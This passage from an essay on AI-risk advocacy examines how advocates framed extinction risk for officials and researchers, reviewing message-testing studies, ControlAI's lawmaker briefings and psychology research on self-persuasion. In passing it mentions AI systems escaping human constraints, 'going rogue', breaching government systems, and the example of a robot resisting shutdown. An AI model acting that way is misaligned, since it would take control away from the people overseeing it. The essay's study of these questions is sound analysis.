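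Habryka sympathised with people who find the worry hard to explain, because he had the same trouble with contractors and donors, but he objected to evasion when the listener had already raised the subject. His example was Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, who later ran the RAND Corporation. When a senator mentioned apocalyptic risks from AI and asked how likely they were and how soon they might come, Matheny answered that he didn't know. Habryka thought this was deliberately obscure. It may also have been honest, since nobody knows, but a person with a rough estimate could have given it without explaining anything first.

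OliviaJ and Habryka both disliked the habit of hiding connections. A few people in AI governance, outside Washington, had told OliviaJ that they would play down their friendship with her if anyone asked, and wanted her to do the same. She thought advocates could leave their links to effective altruism unmentioned, but should not deny them when asked. Habryka feared that officials would one day notice how many of their advisers came from one small movement with strong beliefs, and would react with something like McCarthyism. The Trump administration's attacks on effective altruism in 2026 partly matched this fear, though they also targeted talk of "doom" and not only the movement's influence.

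One reader of the dialogue, who had worked in Washington, recalled that people there fairly often withheld information for strategic reasons or chose framings they knew were misleading. Another suggested that advocates needn't dwell on their strangest beliefs, but that an official who later learned all of them shouldn't be surprised. By that standard, OliviaJ's mention of extinction is important even if it lasts ten seconds, because without it an official who heard a speech about terrorists would be surprised to learn what the speaker really feared.

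Habryka also blamed the cautious people for lost time. For about five years, he said, those working on AI governance had usually been the loudest in telling everyone else not to talk publicly about extinction. Holden Karnofsky had shown an early form of this caution in 2016, when he feared that publicity would lead to premature regulation. In 2023 others stopped following the advice and published open letters, one calling for a pause in AI development and another comparing the risk of extinction to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Habryka thought these letters were what had moved policy, and he guessed they could have come at least a year earlier.

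He admitted that the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 was another explanation, because officials might have laughed at the letters before then. OliviaJ leaned towards this view. The release and the letters came within a few months of each other, so the timing doesn't show which mattered more.

### Superintelligence in official language

By the autumn of 2026, presidents were discussing superintelligence. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI, which Axios called a "super intelligence" dialogue. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping talked about AI again in Shenzhen in November. In its account of that meeting, China called for AI to remain "always under human control". Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but did not explain what they were.

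The same month, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The White House had also discussed an intelligence explosion in 2016, but said it should have little effect on policy. The term describes a process that speeds itself up, so it implies something about takeoff, unlike "accident" or "loss of control".

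Some advocates nevertheless say that policymakers are worried about the wrong risks. In mid-2026, the head of a think tank in France complained that most of the officials he meets are busy with bias, deepfakes and cyberattacks, and that many have never discussed losing control of AI. The latest ministerial declaration of the G7 group of rich democracies covered cyberattacks and biological weapons but left out loss of control. The same advocate counted 40 members of the US Congress who had publicly discussed general AI or loss of control, far more than in early 2023 but only about 7 per cent of Congress.

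Both accounts can be true. A president can talk about superintelligence at a summit while the people who draft laws and declarations work on something else, and a person can use the word without believing that superintelligence is likely soon.

The earlier caution may have been necessary, even though officials now say openly what advocates had been afraid to say to them. Officials in 2026 have seen much more capable AI than officials had in 2016, and a statement that sounds reasonable now might have ended a meeting ten years earlier. Caution may also have done some good. Arnold and Toner asked for government testing of AI in 2021, and Britain had an institute for it two years later. Nobody has shown that their paper led to the institute, but officials could grant their request without believing in superintelligence.

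The White House report is better evidence against the caution, because it shows what officials could tolerate at the time. They were willing to write about human extinction, but they had no reason to think that it might come soon, or too quickly for them to respond. Advocates couldn't give them one by describing the risk as accidents, and an honest advocate in 2016 couldn't have given them a strong one by any means. Even Jessica Taylor at MIRI assumed, without much confidence, that general AI might arrive within a couple of decades. But saying "perhaps within 20 years, and perhaps with almost no warning" would have directly challenged the council's argument that the same policies would do in either case.

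Some organisations have also remained cautious after some of the reasons for caution have gone. In 2026 about ten organisations, most of which had already signed a public call for "red lines" that AI must not cross, sent a joint submission to an international consultation on AI. It repeatedly referred to unacceptable risks but named none, not even cyberattacks. The organisations wanted the submission to give them access to officials, and feared that an official who disagreed with a named risk would dismiss all of it. The French think tank pressed them to name the risks. When they wouldn't, it declined to sign and sent its own submission.

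## Which descriptions of AI risk persuade researchers and officials

The organisations that named no risks in their 2026 submission assumed that officials respond better to a mild message. A British campaign, assuming the opposite, had spent more than a year asking lawmakers to support a statement whose first sentence mentions human extinction, and more than 100 did. Others have tested mild and alarming descriptions of AI risk on machine-learning researchers and on the public.

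### What machine-learning researchers liked

Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, picked authors at random from three leading machine-learning conferences and paid them to read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. About 28 researchers went through all eight in the same order. They rated each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative they found it. The three ratings together gave this ranking:

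| Rank | Introduction | Place in the reading order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt, *More Is Different for AI* | 3 |
| 2 | Vael Gates, *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* | 7 |
| 3 | Sam Bowman, *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns* | 2 |
| 4 | John Schulman, *Frequent arguments about alignment* | 8 |
| 5 | Stuart Russell, *Of Myths and Moonshine* | 1 |
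| 6 | Paul Christiano, *Current work in AI Alignment* | 6 |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra, *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* | 5 |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith, *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* | 4 |

The pieces by Cotra and Carlsmith, which came last, were among the most direct about catastrophe. In their comments, researchers often said they disliked philosophical arguments and an emphasis on fear or existential risk. They wanted empirical evidence, presented by AI researchers. Steinhardt, whose piece came first, co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Gates and Burns noted that effective altruists tend to like the pieces by Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith, and concluded that advocates needed more material written by machine-learning researchers for their colleagues.

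So far this supports the advocates who chose milder language, because Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk, as one reader pointed out in the LessWrong discussion of Gates and Burns. But Gates's own talk came second, and it deals with alignment and existential risk throughout. It reports how about 100 AI researchers responded to the arguments.

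The average liking score was 5.7 for Steinhardt and 5.4 for Gates. Another reader calculated that a gap at least this large would turn up 29 per cent of the time even if researchers liked the two equally. That figure is only a rough guide, because the calculation treats the scores as coming from two separate groups when the same people gave both. The researchers also knew that Gates was running the survey and had not yet paid them, though Gates thought they seemed happy to criticise.

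Steinhardt's posts aren't especially gradualist either. He argues that making an AI system larger can give it new kinds of behaviour, sometimes abruptly, so experience with today's systems is an incomplete guide to later ones. Researchers who disliked speculation about extinction evidently didn't mind his argument that larger systems could behave in unexpected ways.

The researchers could see who had written each piece, and one reader suspected that they were mostly responding to status, finding an argument insightful if it came from somebody they respected and speculative if it came from a stranger. The reader suggested repeating the study with the authors' names swapped, but Gates didn't expect to have the time or money. Status can't explain the whole ranking, because Christiano and Schulman also co-wrote the 2016 paper and Christiano's own piece still came sixth.

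A more serious problem is that people can like a text without changing their minds. Oren Etzioni, for example, had praised the 2016 paper without becoming any more worried about extinction. Several readers made this point, and one noted that an article that didn't mention AI risk could have won. The reader who had described Steinhardt's posts guessed that most researchers would read them and continue their careers unaffected, while those who watched Gates would at least learn the basic arguments for catastrophe. Nobody had data to check this.

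### What researchers had not heard of

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, did measure whether readings changed people's minds. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 replies. He first asked how well they knew several ideas from AI safety. The table gives the percentage who had never heard of an idea or had only heard of it:

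| Idea | Academics | All experts |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 80% | 77% |
| Instrumental convergence | 70% | 63% |
| Scalable oversight | 63% | 58% |
| The alignment problem | 30% | 33% |

Instrumental convergence is the tendency of systems with different goals to seek the same intermediate ones, as when a sandwich-making robot resists being switched off. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. Most of these experts were unfamiliar even with scalable oversight, one of the five research problems in a respectable paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

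However, people can know an idea without knowing its name. Fifty-one per cent of the experts agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, so at least some of those who didn't know the term "instrumental convergence" accepted a large part of the idea. And 43 per cent were just as unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, a standard concept in machine-learning theory.

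Field found that experts who knew AI safety terms worried more. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 per cent thought people could always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. He suggested that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement. But people who are already worried also have more reason to learn the terms, and about a tenth of his sample worked in AI safety, many recruited through a fellowship in the subject. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23, so knowing the term accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers.

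The experts' agreement with general statements was not very informative. About 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent agreed that these risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20 per cent agreed with both statements. An advocate who quoted only the first figure would make the field sound much more worried than it was.

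To test persuasion, Field randomly assigned each participant one of four readings: Russell's essay, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a Wired article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Participants rated nine statements about AI before and after reading. Their concern rose slightly on average, but Field found no significant effect and no clear difference between the readings. Participants found Russell's essay the most convincing. One participant, evidently responding to Aschenbrenner, complained about predictions that simply extend a trend.

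Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. Answers to a typical question had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points on a five-point scale, so the difference between two groups had a standard error of about

1.2 × √(2 ÷ 22) ≈ 0.36 points.

A gap would have to be about twice that, or 0.7 points, to stand out from chance. Comparing each person's answers before and after is more sensitive, but Field could still have missed a modest effect from a few minutes' reading. His result counts against the idea that the right text will quickly convert researchers, but it doesn't establish that mild and alarming texts work equally well.

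### Telling British lawmakers about extinction

In late 2024 ControlAI, a non-profit organisation that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, began asking British lawmakers for a public commitment. In its statement, ControlAI first reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It then says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and asks for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

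Leticia García Martínez, who leads this work, first showed the text to some lawmakers and their staff. They told her nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". OliviaJ had heard much the same in Washington. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she sometimes believed the warnings but kept the word because she thought it accurately described what leading experts feared.

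The results for Britain, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, are as follows:

| Date | Meetings | Supporters | Share of those briefed who gave support |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Over 70 | Not given | About 1 in 3 |
| February 2026 | 140 first briefings | Over 100 | Not given |
| May 2026 | Over 160 | 125 | 48.5% |
| August 2026 | Not given | Over 125 | Not given |

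The first row comes from García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), and the second from her later account. The third comes from lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, and the last from ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, which also reports more than 30 supporters in Canada and more than 400 lawmakers briefed in four countries.

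The insiders were wrong that nobody would sign. But the lawmakers who gave ControlAI 45 minutes were probably more open to the subject than those who didn't. According to *ControlAI's 2025 impact report* (Andrea, 2026), the group began by approaching all British lawmakers without introductions. It won over about half of those it met, but its 125 supporters were about 9 per cent of all parliamentarians by lgonza's estimate. Many of the others may never have read the invitation.

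The success rate also rose over time. If a third of the first 70 people gave their support, and 48.5 per cent of all 160 did, then about 60 per cent of the later 90 must have, assuming nobody in the first group changed their mind later. García Martínez says the first ten supporters were the hardest to find, because each felt they were taking a risk. Once there were 40 or 50, they began introducing colleagues, and the campaign spread by itself. If she is right, the penalty for making a strange claim depends heavily on how many respectable people have already made it, and falls mostly on the first few.

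She says it also helped that AI was visibly improving and that fake sexual images had made its harms harder for lawmakers to ignore. Constituents had also sent thousands of emails, though lgonza credits these with only five to ten signatures.

lgonza compared the campaign with eight others in Britain and found it among the fastest. ControlAI recruited about 94 lawmakers a year, against 87 for a 2011 campaign for a referendum on leaving the European Union and about 45 for a campaign for a climate and nature bill. lgonza belongs to a group that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and openly declares the conflict of interest. In any case, these comparisons are between AI and other subjects. To learn whether blunt wording works better than mild wording, ControlAI would have had to offer some lawmakers a version without "extinction", and it didn't.

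The statement is also less blunt than the campaign. Its first sentence says that eminent people have called extinction a priority, which is true whether or not the signatory agrees with them. A lawmaker worried about fake images or foreign hackers could support the request for regulation and treat the sentence about extinction as background. García Martínez counts every signature as an acknowledgement of the concern, and some lawmakers have since spoken about it in Parliament, but a signature alone doesn't show how worried a person is.

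She explains how developers train AI before she explains how people might lose control of it, because most lawmakers she met lacked that background. She found that 80 to 85 per cent of them knew only a little about AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. Others assumed that a machine that deceives people must be conscious or evil, or that an engineer must have programmed it to deceive. One lawmaker was sure a company's board would stop any dangerous project.

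Another lawmaker interrupted her to ask what they were supposed to do about the problem. Since then she has brought up practical steps earlier in conversations. Campaigners for better bus services have an obvious request to make of a politician, and people warning about extinction need one too.

In September 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister to back a ban on superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that ControlAI drafted the bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced, and that bills of this kind very rarely become law. The government said a ban was not the right approach. ControlAI has persuaded a good many lawmakers, but most of them don't run departments, and ministers would have to deal with the economic and diplomatic problems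 a ban would cause.

### The extinction statement of 2023

ControlAI's opening sentence borrows from a statement the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023. The statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

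The statement was an unplanned test of blunt language. Amodei signed it seven years after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warned against invoking extreme scenarios. The people who signed became the witnesses whom other advocates cite, which suggests that the word "extinction" is not enough to destroy a speaker's credibility with politicians.

García Martínez says that if she tells lawmakers in a meeting that AI poses an extinction risk, they ask her to prove it, and she doesn't have the standing to do so. If she instead says that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies have called extinction risk a priority, and shows them the list of names, they read through it. Some remark, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates," and then they want to know why these people are worried. The claim is equally strange in both versions, but the second relies on the credit, in Hollander's sense, of the people on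 the list rather than her own.

Some lawmakers reply that technology executives exaggerate AI's power to attract investors. She answers that Hinton left Google to speak freely, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same.

But the statement did not lead quickly to strict laws. lgonza could find only one serving legislator anywhere who had signed it, the American congressman Ted Lieu, who had already described himself as "freaked out" by advanced AI. A year later, Lieu was unconvinced that Congress needed to crack down. "I would need to know what is the threat or the harm," he said in POLITICO's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. Jay Obernolte, who chaired the House task force on AI and had spent months talking to IBM and its allies, told the same reporter that more lawmakers were openly questioning whether advanced models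 were so dangerous.

Lieu had accepted a one-sentence statement about extinction but still didn't know what he was supposed to prevent. The statement doesn't explain how AI could cause extinction and, like the 2016 paper, doesn't mention takeoff speed. These omissions helped people with very different expectations sign it. They also made it easy for lobbyists to attack, because a lawmaker who has heard only that experts are afraid has little to say in reply to an expert who isn't.

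The test has no control group either, because nobody published a milder statement with the same signatures in the same month. ChatGPT had also come out only six months earlier. In 2016, the same sentence might have failed even with similar signatories, most of whom would probably have refused to sign it then.

### Meetings with congressional offices

Advocates in Washington have published less about their results. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Orpheus and hath discuss 50 to 70 meetings that Orpheus held in May and June 2023, around the time the extinction statement appeared. According to lgonza, ControlAI had briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 offices by spring 2026, but lgonza doesn't give an American success rate to compare with the British one.

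The advocate Mass_Driver, whom García Martínez quotes, was shocked by how little the offices knew. In December 2024, at least five offices were surprised that whistleblower protection laws didn't cover AI developers. In February 2025, a member of Congress didn't know that people can't simply read a language model to see how it works. In April 2025, the director of a district office asked for help explaining what a data centre is.

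Karnofsky's team had found the same unfamiliarity among researchers in 2016. Someone who has never heard of a risk may well find it outlandish at first, but that is a different problem from having considered and rejected it. Mass_Driver's answer was to send many more people to talk to politicians.

By April 2026, some members of Congress were raising existential worries about AI themselves. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article reproduced by the Office of Rep. Min, reports that these worries came up when a subcommittee met to discuss AI's potential. The lawmakers also worried about sensitive government data and pornographic fakes.

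### Do warnings of extinction distract people from present harms?

Many researchers who study bias or misinformation objected to talk of extinction because they thought it would draw attention away from harm that AI was already doing. That is a reason to prefer milder descriptions, separate from any wish to avoid embarrassment. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this concern in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of immediate harm or a benefit, and then asked what worried them.

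Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it without making them less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. These immediate harms remained the larger concern whatever people had read. Fabrizio Gilardi said in a University of Zurich release that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

Emma Hoes summed up the result online as people putting current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". The LessWrong essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* called that phrase obnoxious but argued that it made the finding more believable, since any bias she had would have favored the opposite result.

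This test has by far the largest sample of the message tests here, and it counts against one practical argument for avoiding the word "extinction". But the participants were members of the public reading headlines, and people can worry about two problems at once more easily than institutions can work on both. The organisers of the Bletchley summit, for example, left bias and job losses to other bodies. Talk of extinction might therefore displace other AI risks from a government's agenda even if the public stays just as worried about them.

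### Does embarrassment cause the bad reception?

Rob Bensinger of MIRI argued for plain speaking in 2022. His colleague Nate Soares did the same in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), published shortly before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares claims that advocates cause some of the bad reception they get. He argues that people are good at reading social cues, so if a speaker seems ashamed of believing that AI may kill everyone, listeners conclude that the belief is shameful. They are more likely to treat the danger as serious and widely recognised if the speaker does.

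On this account, the fear of ridicule can be self-fulfilling. An advocate who expects to sound foolish mentions extinction hesitantly, gets an awkward response and decides to leave it out next time.

Soares describes a dinner with an elected official where he had encouraged the other guests to say what they really thought. The boldest of them suggested that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that their own worries were much bigger and included AI that improves itself and wipes out humanity, starting perhaps within three years.

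Soares's other evidence is the response to the book, which he and Yudkowsky sent to possible endorsers before publication. Of the seven national security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly, one gave qualified praise and one had no time. People with a slight personal connection to the authors, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, also responded well. But famous strangers mostly didn't reply, and most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment. Soares reports all of this himself. He has the least evidence about AI researchers, who were the most inclined to mock the idea in 2014.

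Soares and a friend also drew opposite lessons from the failure of SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The friend helped draft the bill, and Soares had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, but the governor vetoed it. The friend thought the bill had been slightly too controversial and might have survived if it had been a little milder.

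Soares noticed that politicians such as Ted Cruz and JD Vance described AI regulation as a threat to competition with China or a gift to large companies. He took this to mean that they hadn't understood the danger at all. He thought a request for annual reports might even have seemed suspicious, because people who expect everyone to die would surely ask for more. He conceded that the episode fitted both views and so didn't show which was right. The friend later found the book's endorsements surprising, but pointed out that what works in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

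Embarrassment and a bad reception could also go together because speakers are more embarrassed in front of hostile audiences. Soares's anecdotes can't separate the two explanations. An experiment could, by training each speaker to deliver the same words both confidently and apologetically, then randomly assigning each audience to one of the two deliveries.

One reader agreed that people should state their concerns without shame, but thought they should first find a position they can defend with confidence. That reader could confidently defend the claim that the threat is real and society should do more about it, but not the claim that everyone will die. The reader also wasn't convinced that people should always bring the subject up.

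Another reader thought it was a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when listeners don't find it obvious. They may wonder whether the speaker takes them for idiots, and they lose the chance to say that they disagree. This reader had once given a talk that left that impression, and now tries to signal which claims are harder to accept. Soares agreed that speakers should consider what their listeners believe. He used "courage" to mean naming the real problem, which a person can do politely and while admitting doubt.

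A third worried about arguments that "even a tiny chance of extinction deserves attention". Most people have heard such arguments before and have learned to ignore them, so this milder claim is less persuasive than saying the risk is large. Soares thought people who make the milder claim while privately expecting a large risk do a lot of damage, and he blamed timidity.

García Martínez's experience fits Soares's advice about what to say better than his advice about how to say it. She says the same thing to every party and warns that lawmakers will notice if the message changes with the audience. But she distrusts displays of confidence, which are common in Parliament, and has had more success admitting what she doesn't know.

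### The argument for familiar concerns

The organisations behind the 2026 joint submission had a practical reason for leaving out extinction. A coalition has to agree on a text, and every risk it names gives somebody a reason to object. If each of four risks put off a different tenth of officials, naming all four would put off 40 per cent of them, while referring only to "unacceptable risks" would put off none.

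Some evidence supports starting with familiar concerns. Hoes and Gilardi found that the public worries more about immediate harms, so a campaign about those harms begins with more potential allies. Gates and Burns found that researchers liked practical and technical material. One reader who commented on their study defended starting with uncontroversial ideas, because researchers who begin thinking about a subject may reach the more alarming arguments on their own a year later.

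The weakness of this approach is that people may agree to very little. Lieu, who was open to regulation, said he couldn't legislate without knowing what harm he was trying to stop. A text that names no risk would have helped him even less than the extinction statement. Appealing to familiar concerns can also lead to policies that don't address unfamiliar ones. For example, an official who fears faked videos might support a rule about labelling them.

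ControlAI's statement is partly a compromise between the two approaches. It mentions extinction but justifies regulation on national security grounds, and it praises AI that advances science and medicine. García Martínez advises campaigners to compromise on details but not on anything the policy depends on. She treated the word "extinction" as something not to compromise on, whereas the organisations in 2026 thought they could do without it.

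Any such comparison is harder in 2026, because events have also given lawmakers reasons to worry about AI. In November, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) reported that leading companies had disclosed their own systems going rogue, and that AI agents had breached government systems in Australia and the United States. Lake is listed as a supporter on ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, so the briefings may have helped bring about the debate. But a lawmaker who has read about such breaches needs less persuading than one who knows AI only from everyday uses such as finding recipes. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) likewise links the bills in Britain and America to growing fear of systems that escape human control.

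### Takeoff speed in the tests

None of these tests isolated takeoff speed. The eight introductions that Gates and Burns used differ in author, style, length and subject. Aschenbrenner's account of rapid progress is also the most emotional of the four texts Field tested. Hoes and Gilardi varied the kind of harm. Even the blunt campaigners say little about speed in the texts they ask people to sign. ControlAI's website warns that superintelligence could arrive before 2030, but that date would fit a takeoff of either a week or five years.

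The evidence that lawmakers will tolerate the word "extinction" doesn't show how they would respond to Anna, the imaginary researcher who expects takeoff to last a week. They might find her no stranger than anyone else who warns of extinction. Or they might accept that AI could destroy humanity over several years, with time for committees and treaties, but stop listening when she says it could take days.

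Anna could test this by giving randomly chosen groups of officials the same explanation of how people might lose control of AI, but telling some that takeoff would last a week and others five years. She would then ask how plausible they found the danger, how much they trusted her on other subjects, and what they would do about it this year. If advocates were right to fear sounding outlandish, the officials who heard "a week" should trust her less. If Raemon was right that people hear "slow" as "far away", those who heard "five years" should be less willing to act now.

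## Whether advocates came to believe what they said in public

Few advocates kept private estimates of takeoff speed from before and after they began their outreach, so nobody can directly check whether their beliefs moved towards their public statements.

The available evidence is a set of psychology experiments on people who argued for something, and some dated statements by prominent researchers about takeoff.

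### How a message turns into a belief

A speaker can persuade herself of what she says in public without ever lying. Suppose Maria, a researcher, thinks fast and slow takeoff are equally likely and knows six good arguments for each. She builds her talk for officials from the arguments for a slow takeoff because they will find those easier to accept. She gives the talk many times, answering objections and thinking of better examples, but does no further work on the arguments for a fast takeoff.

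A year later, a friend asks Maria what she really expects. If she can recall 90 per cent of the arguments for a slow takeoff, which she has rehearsed, and 40 per cent of those for a fast one, which she has neglected, she remembers on average 5.4 arguments for slow and 2.4 for fast. That means 69 per cent of the arguments she remembers favour a slow takeoff. If she bases her confidence on that share, it has risen from 50 to 69 per cent without her learning anything about AI.

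She mistakenly treats what she remembers as a fair sample of the evidence, though she selected it to suit an audience. She could correct this by returning to the evidence she left out, but she would first have to notice the mistake.

### Saying is believing

In 1978 Tory Higgins and William Rholes tested whether people come to remember what they said in place of what they had learned. *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory* (Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll, 2005) describes the method. Participants read a short essay about a man whose behaviour was open to interpretation. For example, someone who rarely relies on other people could be independent or aloof. Each participant then described the man, without naming him, to a listener who supposedly knew him and had to guess who he was. The experimenters let participants know that the listener either liked or disliked him.

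Participants described the man more kindly to listeners who liked him. When the experimenters later asked them to write down the original essay as accurately as they could, their recollections were biased in the same direction as their descriptions, even after two weeks. Participants who knew the listener's opinion and expected to describe the man, but never did, showed no such bias.

The effect can be very large. In a pilot study with 37 people, Kopietz, Hellmann and colleagues (2010), in *Shared-Reality Effects on Memory*, found a difference of 1.24 standard deviations between the recollections of people who had written for a friendly listener and those who had written for a hostile one. A random person from the first group would have a more favourable memory than a random person from the second about 81 per cent of the time. Studies this small often overestimate effects, but other researchers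 have found the bias repeatedly, and *The Influence of Communication Modality on the “Saying-Is-Believing” Effect* reports it both online and face to face. The people in the pilot had read the essay before they heard what the listener thought, much as an advocate has usually formed a view of AI before meeting a sceptical official.

The bias has limits that matter for outreach. Echterhoff, Higgins and Levine (2009) review this research and report that people who adapted their descriptions to earn money or amuse the listener did so even more strongly than usual, yet their memories stayed unbiased. The same was true of German students who adapted their descriptions for a Turkish listener, apparently out of politeness, but trusted that listener's judgement less. People seem to come to believe their own message when they want to work out the truth with the listener, and much less when they only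 want something from the listener.

### Arguing for a position you don't hold

A 1959 experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith came a little closer to arguing about policy than describing a stranger kindly does. Students spent an hour on boring tasks, and the experimenters then paid some of them $1 and others $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. According to *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021), the students paid $1 later rated the tasks 1.8 points more interesting, on a scale from −5 to 5, than students who had told no lie, while those paid $20 rated them only 0.4 points higher. Festinger's explanation was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own opinion. On this account, $20 was enough to justify the lie but $1 was not, so the students paid $1 eased their discomfort by changing their opinion.

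Later psychologists mostly varied choice instead of payment. They asked people to write essays against their own views and reminded some that they were free to refuse. In 1983 Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper did this with ten people in each group and found a very large difference of 2.40 standard deviations. In 2024 Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues ran a modified version with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories (*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*). In most of the laboratories, students had five minutes to argue for higher tuition fees at their own university.

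This time the freedom to refuse made no difference (−0.03 standard deviations). But students who argued for the unpopular policy ended up 0.26 standard deviations more favorable to it than students who wrote about something else. The averages were 2.60 and 2.14 on a nine-point scale, so both groups were still firmly against it.

Discomfort doesn't explain the shift very well either. Among students who had freely argued against their own view, those who felt most uncomfortable liked the policy least afterwards. A simpler explanation is that the students spent five minutes looking for good arguments and found some. Vaidis and colleagues consider this plausible but don't think their experiment can settle it. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers et al. (2024) answered critics of the replication and concluded that the reliability of the whole method is doubtful.

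Under the older theory, advocates whose jobs require a mild message should be fairly safe from coming to believe it, because the job explains why they say it. But in the replication, people who followed instructions shifted their views as much as people who felt free to refuse, so advocates can't count on that protection.

The experiment closest to real advocacy took place at four international debating competitions. The organisers randomly assigned 473 debaters to one side of each motion and gave them 15 minutes to prepare. Schwardmann and colleagues then asked them about facts that would help one side. Before a debate on free movement in the European Union, for instance, the researchers asked how likely it was that more than 35 per cent of Britons in a survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in Europe's border-free area. Debaters could win money for accurate answers.

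After those 15 minutes, the two sides were 7 percentage points apart on the facts and 6 points apart on how likely their side of the motion was to win in other rooms, where their own skill couldn't affect the result. Both gaps were about a quarter of a standard deviation, roughly a fifth of the average in laboratory studies. The gaps were about the same size after an hour of hearing the other side's arguments, and a prize ten times larger didn't clearly shrink them. More experienced debaters shifted less on the facts but no less in their confidence that their side would win. Before the debate, the amount debaters gave to a charity on their side of the issue hardly shifted.

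Debaters whose beliefs happened to match their side also scored higher. If the same holds for outreach, advocates who believe the mild message will deliver it better, which gives them an incentive to believe it.

The two sides moved in opposite directions by about 3.5 points each, so the 7-point gap between them overstates the effect on any one speaker. An advocate who starts at even odds and argues for a slow takeoff would move to about 53.5 per cent, much less than Maria's 69.

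### Which experiments resemble years of outreach

Those 3.5 points came from a single quarter of an hour. Suppose each talk pushes a speaker's belief by *s* points and a fraction *f* of the accumulated shift fades before the next talk. The shift then levels off just after a talk at

total shift = *s* ÷ *f*

With *s* = 3.5, the total shift is about 4 points if 90 per cent fades between talks, and 35 points if only 10 per cent does. How serious a problem self-persuasion is for a movement therefore depends largely on *f*, the share that fades, which nobody has measured for advocates. Higgins and Rholes found biased memories after two weeks, so some of the shift can last. Later talks may well have less effect than the first.

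It also depends on who is listening. The table sets conditions that psychologists have tested beside the nearest cases in outreach:

| Condition | Did speakers' memories shift? | Nearest case in outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting the message for a reward or out of politeness | No | An adviser softens a warning to keep access to an office |
| Feeling unsure of one's own judgement | Yes, but not among confident speakers | Almost anyone forecasting takeoff |
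| Speaking to an equal | Yes | A machine-learning researcher talks to a colleague |
| Speaking to a superior | No | An adviser briefs a minister |
| Speaking to an outsider | Usually not | A philosopher addresses engineers |

The last row has an exception. *Shared Reality in Intergroup Communication* (Echterhoff, Kopietz and Higgins) found that the bias returned when outsiders had relevant expertise, or when three of them all agreed. Machine-learning researchers had that expertise in 2016, and most of the ones advocates met thought superintelligence was a distraction. *How Group Perception Affects What People Share and How People Feel* (Liang, Lin and Souma, 2021) found that speakers also adapted to a large audience, and shifted their own impressions, when they saw it as a single group and trusted it.

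Many advocates, however, didn't trust machine-learning researchers on this subject. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described their attitude in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). Many machine-learning researchers disliked the arguments but rarely wrote down why, and some critics had plainly not read them. People who had studied the arguments found it easy to conclude that the critics didn't understand them. If trusting an audience makes speakers more likely to believe their own message, this contempt would have made advocates somewhat less likely to believe what they said in public.

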